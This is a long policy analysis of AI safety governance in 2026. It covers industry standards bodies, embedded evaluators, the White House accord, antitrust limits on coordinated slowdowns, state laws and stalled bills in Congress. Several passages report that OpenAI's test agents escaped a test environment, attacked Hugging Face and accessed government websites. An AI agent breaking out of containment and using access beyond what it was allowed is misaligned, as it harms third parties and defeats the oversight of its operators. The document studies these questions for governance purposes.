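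OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to set up a body of this kind without waiting for a law. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

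Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted the government involved. White House officials drafted an order for a public-private body, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

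Huang thinks a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous one. Both arguments work best when the danger falls on customers, but the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that nobody had bought.

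The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, already does some of this testing, but some planners doubt that it has the resources to keep up. Stan (2026) also reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not specified any enforcement powers. By early December, no launch had been confirmed.

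| | FINRA | Hassabis's body at first | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None proposed | None announced |
| Public supervision | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Power over sales | Can put a broker out of business | None until review becomes compulsory | None announced |

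### A public authority, or evaluators on the inside

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much stronger proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified outsider would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

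Amodei would limit the government's power to those four dangers and add protections against political favoritism. This precaution is reasonable because the Pentagon had penalized Anthropic a few months earlier for refusing a contract term.

The June plan would bind free riders, but it would need a new law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added a step that a company can take alone, and committed Anthropic to it. Under this step, "embedded evaluators" from outside organizations would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* describes desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company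 trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside some banks.

Giving evaluators access to the training process would help close the gap left by a review that begins shortly before release. But under the proposal, evaluators would only verify and report, and the company would still decide whether to continue.

The essay's next step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. In an example from Holland & Knight, a developer whose model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before going further. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power they used or their reliance on AI to improve AI.

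Outsiders would struggle to check such limits. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares them with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data center training a new model looks like one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only at companies that let them in. Amodei's last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would require checking Chinese developers too, and nobody has yet shown how to do that.

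### What six companies promised the White House

The accord of September 29, 2026 is the most concrete agreement so far. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies build their own large models.

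The signatories agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3 the White House announced dates for parts of each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, with minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
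| An internal team that checks those controls | Form it by December 31, 2026 | Whether it can stop a project |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | When the first audit is due |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | What follows if it finds a breach |

The accord creates no legal duty and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but set no date for finishing them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine frontier models before release.

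The deadlines are still useful because the public can see within weeks whether each company has hired someone. But this will reveal little about the quality of the audit, since a signatory could meet every date by hiring a friendly consultant and holding one board meeting.

In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the Canadian developer Cohere and France's Mistral, joined a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

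On December 4, executives from six AI and technology companies attended King Charles III's launch of the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. Because there are so many pledges, a company can join the one with the weakest requirements.

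### What would make a review credible?

In their paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against a standard. They describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. An audit at either end of that range would satisfy the White House accord.

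Both jobs require access to information that the company keeps from the public, which embedded evaluators should be able to get. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it. If a company withholds a document or edits a report, outsiders need to know.

Reviewers also need to be independent of whoever pays them. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator on September 18, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers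 published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate and should accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Accenture seems to fail the researchers' test. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. An evaluator that earns money when customers adopt a model has a reason to play down the model's faults, even if its fee for the evaluation is fixed.

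Anthropic is also negotiating with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics question METR's independence too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that one of METR's funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties are less direct than a consulting contract, but a shared fund that assigned evaluators to companies would avoid much of this dispute.

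An auditor with good access and no conflicts of interest still needs a standard to test against. If each company writes its own, the auditor can only confirm that the company follows its own rules, which is roughly what auditors did for American chemical manufacturers. Hassabis would let developers help write the tests at first. Later, the testing body would write its own tests, keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them, and update them perhaps every three months.

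The power to delay a release is the hardest one for companies to grant. Suppose two of every 100 new models are dangerous, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. On average, they would delay 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. Those delays could be well worth it if they were short and the dangers were severe. But a company that has lost a month to a false alarm will want the right to appeal, and customers will want to know what they are missing.

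Of these proposals, only Amodei's June plan and the later, compulsory stage of Hassabis's would let someone outside the company stop a release. Reviewers without that power could still have some influence by publishing their findings before the launch, since managers would then have to explain why they went ahead.

### Carmakers, engineers and competition law

Joint work on safety can serve companies better than it serves the public. In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging each other. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay the technology, partly by agreeing that none would install a device before the others. In 1964, for example, the companies planned not to fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. After California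 approved four devices from independent manufacturers, the companies decided they could fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models.

The carmakers settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed not to hold back one another's work on pollution controls and to offer free licenses to the patents they had shared. No court ruled on the allegations, but the sudden progress in 1964 suggests that outside competition had done more for clean air than cooperation. European regulators later fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

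An AI standards body could go wrong in the same way if its members agreed that none would adopt an expensive safeguard until all did. Competition law protects the public against such a deal, which is a good reason not to exempt the body from it entirely.

The same law can block cooperation that participants sincerely believe is necessary for safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act," the main American competition law. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. It accepted that some ethical rules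 may be lawful, including ones that help competition, but the argument it rejected closely resembles the case for AI companies to slow down together.

### Would an agreed slowdown be legal?

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing how much they help and harm competition. They condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might fall into this second group, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

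The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. A company that stops by itself faces little risk, because the law applies to agreements. A formal deal, in which all the developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a safety test, is much riskier. If each company instead signed a separate contract with a shared auditor who would decide when to pause, the risk would fall somewhere in between. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause effective, including firm commitments, notices to competitors and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that an agreement exists. In the earlier example of five firms, a penalty for cheating made joining worthwhile.

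Four subscribers to AI services have already sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they allege the companies struck a deal when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay, and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a deal, so the suit may well fail. But companies have to pay lawyers to defend such cases, and a company that loses a federal antitrust case can owe three times the damage.

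In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver.

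Officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that current law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy helps companies warn each other about flaws, but it doesn't clearly cover joint decisions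 on how fast to build models or when to release them.

Private lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He would have presented the work as developing joint safety procedures, with delayed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law already protects such agreements. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

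Companies can probably share tests, report incidents to each other and hire the same auditor under current law, as long as each decides for itself what to build and when to release it. An agreement on how fast to develop AI, with penalties for breaking it, is a real legal risk. A federal law gives some protection to joint research, but Felstead explains that it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could amend the law to allow temporary limits that respond to a specific danger.

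A quicker route is for companies to describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Approval would reassure the companies, but customers and state governments could still sue. The department and the Federal Trade Commission are also preparing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They withdrew the old ones in December 2024. Guidelines that described a permissible safety pause in detail would be far safer for the public than a general exemption, which might also protect companies that repeated what the carmakers allegedly did.

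### Newcomers and open models

Ferguson suspects that leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. The cost of review alone could keep them out. If a thorough audit cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend 20 percent.

Several critics make similar accusations about AI. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that a few "commercially aligned" companies should not write the rules behind a waiver from competition law. The American Conservative argues that open models, which anyone can download and run, may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race when it called for everyone to slow down.

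Companies have used standards bodies this way before. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer won an antitrust suit against one of the steel companies, but the Supreme Court did not uphold that victory until 1988, eight years after the vote.

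Supporters of review reply that their plans exempt small companies. Hassabis would exclude start-ups and academics whose models fall below the frontier, and Amodei's June plan would apply only above a threshold of computing power. The start-up in the example would pay nothing for an audit until it trained a frontier model, and the training would probably cost far more than the audit. The big companies are also divided. Zuckerberg and Huang helped to stop the public-private body, while Cohere and Mistral, both much smaller than Google, signed the Paris call. Gomez seems to object more to who writes the safety rules than to the rules themselves.

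This reply is persuasive only if a neutral party defines the frontier. The planned Standards Authority would choose the benchmarks itself. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of reviews but could come under its standards later. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would have little say in writing the rules.

Stricter tests for open models can be fair, because developers can't withdraw published weights or see how people use them. But a rule that made every developer monitor all its users would in effect ban open models, including harmless ones. A fairer test would measure how much more harm someone could do with the new model than with those already available, and would also apply to the founders' own products.

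A board with an independent majority and published reasons for its decisions would make unfair rules easier to spot, but someone also has to be able to overturn them. A small broker that thinks FINRA has punished it unfairly can appeal to the SEC. Under the three companies' plan for their authority, a start-up with a similar complaint would probably have to go to court.

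## Do voluntary commitments lead to law or delay it?

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without government oversight, but a voluntary scheme can gain legal force later. It can show lawmakers which rules are workable, as British drug review did before the Medicines Act 1968. Companies that already follow a rule also have reason to want their rivals bound by it, which is partly why American DNA manufacturers now ask for compulsory screening. But lawmakers can also conclude from a voluntary scheme that they don't need to act. American food companies adopted a mild nutrition standard in 2011 and never faced the tougher guidelines that federal agencies had proposed.

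The same voluntary code may delay a law for years and then supply much of the law's text. The public then has to ask how much harm occurred during the delay and whether the law requires more than the code did.

### Experiments on support for regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can use modest promises to head off strict laws. They ran experiments on three groups that can press for environmental regulation: voters, government officials, and activists, whom they studied with help from the conservation group Audubon. Even fairly modest voluntary programs, in which companies limited their own environmental harm, made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

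Experiments are good evidence that a voluntary program can change opinions, because researchers control what participants learn about it. They are weaker evidence about legislation, which also depends on lobbying, elections and events. If the result applies to AI, the White House accord of September 2026 should reduce support for a law less than a universal agreement would, because Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it.

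Company action can also increase support for a law. Two other studies, of politically divisive practices, found that support for legislation sometimes rose after companies announced they were adopting the practice, although the effect depended on people's political views. These findings may be compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues, because the laws in these two studies required what companies had already agreed to do, while the rules Malhotra and colleagues asked about went well beyond the companies' programs. Voluntary action may therefore make it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass a stricter one.

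Delay does harm even if a good law eventually passes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of boycotts, self-regulation and law, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which companies do just enough to prevent a campaign for a law, is more favorable to self-regulation.

### AI promises that became legal duties

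At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. California made much of this compulsory in January 2026 through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and tell the authorities within 24 hours of any imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

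Company practice influenced this law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it argued that the bill would write leading developers' existing practices into law and stop them from abandoning those practices under competitive pressure. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The veto fits the pattern in the experiments, but Newsom's main stated objection was that the earlier bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them, not that companies were already regulating themselves.

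Other states have gone further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither New York nor California requires an outside audit, but Illinois will under SB 315. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Illinois's annual independent audits begin in 2028, and that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting.

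Under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a developer for breaking a promise but not for openly withdrawing one, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

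The European Union passed its law first and wrote a voluntary code afterwards. The AI Act of 2024 imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

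The European code provides for more outside checking than the California and New York laws, since signatories agree that independent evaluators will usually test their riskiest models. Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. A company has much more reason to take a voluntary code seriously when following it is the easiest way to avoid such a fine.

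### From the Hugging Face attack to deadlock in Congress

Members of Congress proposed many bills in response to the AI incidents of 2026 but had passed none when Tam reviewed the proposals after the accord. Several members named the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents as a reason to legislate. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it on September 9 when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Their bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover and control AI agents. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack.

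The attack also helped revive an older bill. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they wanted a vote on a bill they had introduced in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would fine companies that didn't comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

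Much of September's alarm came from warnings about the future. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Semafor reported that the warning jolted some lawmakers, and Senator Amy Klobuchar said it was clear they needed to act now. On September 12 Amodei called for slower development, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. AI-related shares fell worldwide the following Monday. The New Indian Express reported in *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* that OpenAI disclosed later that month that its agents had tried to access an Australian government site and had accessed the websites of three American federal agencies.

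Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a bill with two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block a release, although the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. If Congress weakened the federal duties during negotiations, developers could end up with fewer obligations than California and New York had already imposed.

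President Trump opposed new rules well before the accord. On September 14 he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill because existing law was adequate. Two days later Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring companies to build an emergency shutdown into advanced models, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software for prescribing drugs. Paul proposed a committee to study the dangers, but Kennedy rejected it as another delay.

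The negotiations had stalled by the morning of September 29, hours before the AI executives had lunch with Trump. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, and both he and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That same day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner used unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop, and Cruz objected, so the bill's failure doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Belmore (2026) reports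 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner intended to continue.

### Did the accord stop the bill?

Cruz blocked Warner's bill on the day the companies signed the accord, but he gave other reasons. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and wanted a role for "independent judges." He also wanted to deal with differing state laws, warned against legislating in haste, and described AI as a race with China. The accord probably didn't cause the deadlock, since the talks had already stalled and Trump had rejected new rules two weeks earlier.

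Some politicians used self-regulation as an argument against legislation. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to a bill. When reporters asked why technology leaders should regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*. Both men had opposed quick legislation before the accord, so the accord may have given them a new argument without changing their minds. A lawmaker who supported a bill in early September and later cited the accord as a reason to drop it would be much better evidence that voluntary promises delayed a law.

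Others involved saw the accord as a possible step toward law. Its signatories, including Trump, wrote that it might make sense to codify its measures "over time." Republican Senator Thom Tillis thought the industry could work out which rules it can operate under, perhaps with some form of certification, and that this might guide state legislatures. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for enormous share sales would put safety before their stock price. Schatz has the stronger argument on incentives, but Tillis may be right about what can pass, given how closely California's law followed existing company practice.

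### Is this already restriction after a disaster?

Public accounts of the 2026 incidents describe agents breaking into computer systems but no deaths or injuries, and Congress did not respond with restrictions. So far, the incidents are closer to near misses in aviation than to disasters like thalidomide or Fukushima, and lawmakers could use them to write rules before a worse failure.

Balleisen's conditions for significant change after a disaster help explain why they didn't. Stalled bills were ready in Congress, and OpenAI was an obvious company to blame, but the harm was mild and few people had suffered it personally. Solender points out that the parties in Congress now cooperate most often after crises. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and that otherwise Congress should take up the issue after the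 election. "We can't wait to have an incident," Warner said in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. He objected even to the Cruz-Klobuchar bill because so much of it concerned reporting incidents after they happened.

A few proposals were very drastic compared with the harm so far. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence" and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Their suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal.

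Supporters of these measures are mainly trying to prevent a catastrophe they expect, and the measures would be out of proportion as a response to the attack on Hugging Face alone. The lawsuit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The attack makes some of those warnings more credible because it shows that agents can escape a test environment and do harm outside it, but it is weak evidence about the chance of human extinction. People who put that chance at 10 percent and people who put it near zero could agree on every detail of the attack and still disagree about a ban.

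The ban could also be hard to write well. A summary of the Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities." Current models already outperform most people at mathematics and programming, so a broad reading might cover products on sale today. If the definition required a system to outperform people at everything, it might not cover a dangerous model that was only as good as people at one task.

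### Four ways to regulate

A society can combine these approaches, for example by using a voluntary code while legislators work on a law, but each has a different weakness.

| Course | Speed | Flexibility | Unwilling firms | Risk of overreaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Weeks or months | High, though companies can also weaken it | Not covered | Low |
| Co-regulation | Often years to set up | Fairly high, if the authority can approve new rules | Covered if a law requires compliance | Moderate, since the authority can correct bad rules |
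| Early statute | About a year for a modest law, often longer | Low, unless an agency can update the details | Covered | Moderate, because forecasts may be wrong |
| Waiting for a disaster | Nothing beforehand, then anything from months to a decade | High beforehand, often low afterwards | Covered only once the law passes | High, especially after a frightening disaster |

The White House accord gave companies about three months to hire outside auditors. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, while the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. California's speed is encouraging, but legislators may have acted quickly because the law mostly required what large developers already did. The table's ratings for overreaction are less certain than those for coverage, because it is much easier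 to establish what the law requires of a company than whether a restriction was excessive.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a form of co-regulation meant to combine industry's technical knowledge with public control. They think governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI. But they also object to leaving the rules to industry standards bodies, whose committees are mostly company employees, because many decisions about AI involve values as well as engineering. How to define discrimination by an algorithm, for example, is partly a question for courts and legislatures.

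In their scheme, a government decides what regulation must achieve and licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it. Companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch. The regulator writes rules, monitors its customers and penalizes violations, and the government audits the results. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. One regulator might use machine learning to find dangerous behavior in data from the cars, while another might develop a cheaper method. Every regulator would have to meet the government's target, so they would compete on cost and efficiency rather than by demanding less safety.

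A regulator could also get licenses in several countries, so a company would not have to deal with a different system in each one. Each government would still set its own goals and could refuse to license a regulator whose methods it distrusted.

The proposal has serious problems when applied to frontier models. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market for regulators. If six equally large developers were split evenly among three regulators, each regulator would lose half its income by losing one customer, which would give it a strong reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark would rely on governments to audit results and revoke the licenses of regulators that cut corners. Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, both companies that such regulators might supervise.

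Results are also hard to audit when the harm is rare. Suppose a regulator supervises five developers for ten years. Under a good regulator, each developer has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and under a bad one, the chance is one in 100. The good regulator would have about a 95 percent chance of getting through the ten years without a catastrophe, but the bad one would still have about a 60 percent chance. A government would therefore have to test the regulator's methods directly, perhaps by planting dangerous behavior in a model to see whether the regulator finds it. That requires some of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack.

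Some of the 2026 bills include parts of this idea. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July, would let a Commerce Department official license independent organizations to assess developers. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulators, these assessors would not necessarily write the rules. The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing in a bill that relies on independent verification organizations could endanger trade secrets.

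Hadfield and Clark's examples of failure are the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the FAA's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also warn of the opposite danger, that legislators might take over from the private regulators after a highly publicized accident and dictate detailed rules. Companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator.
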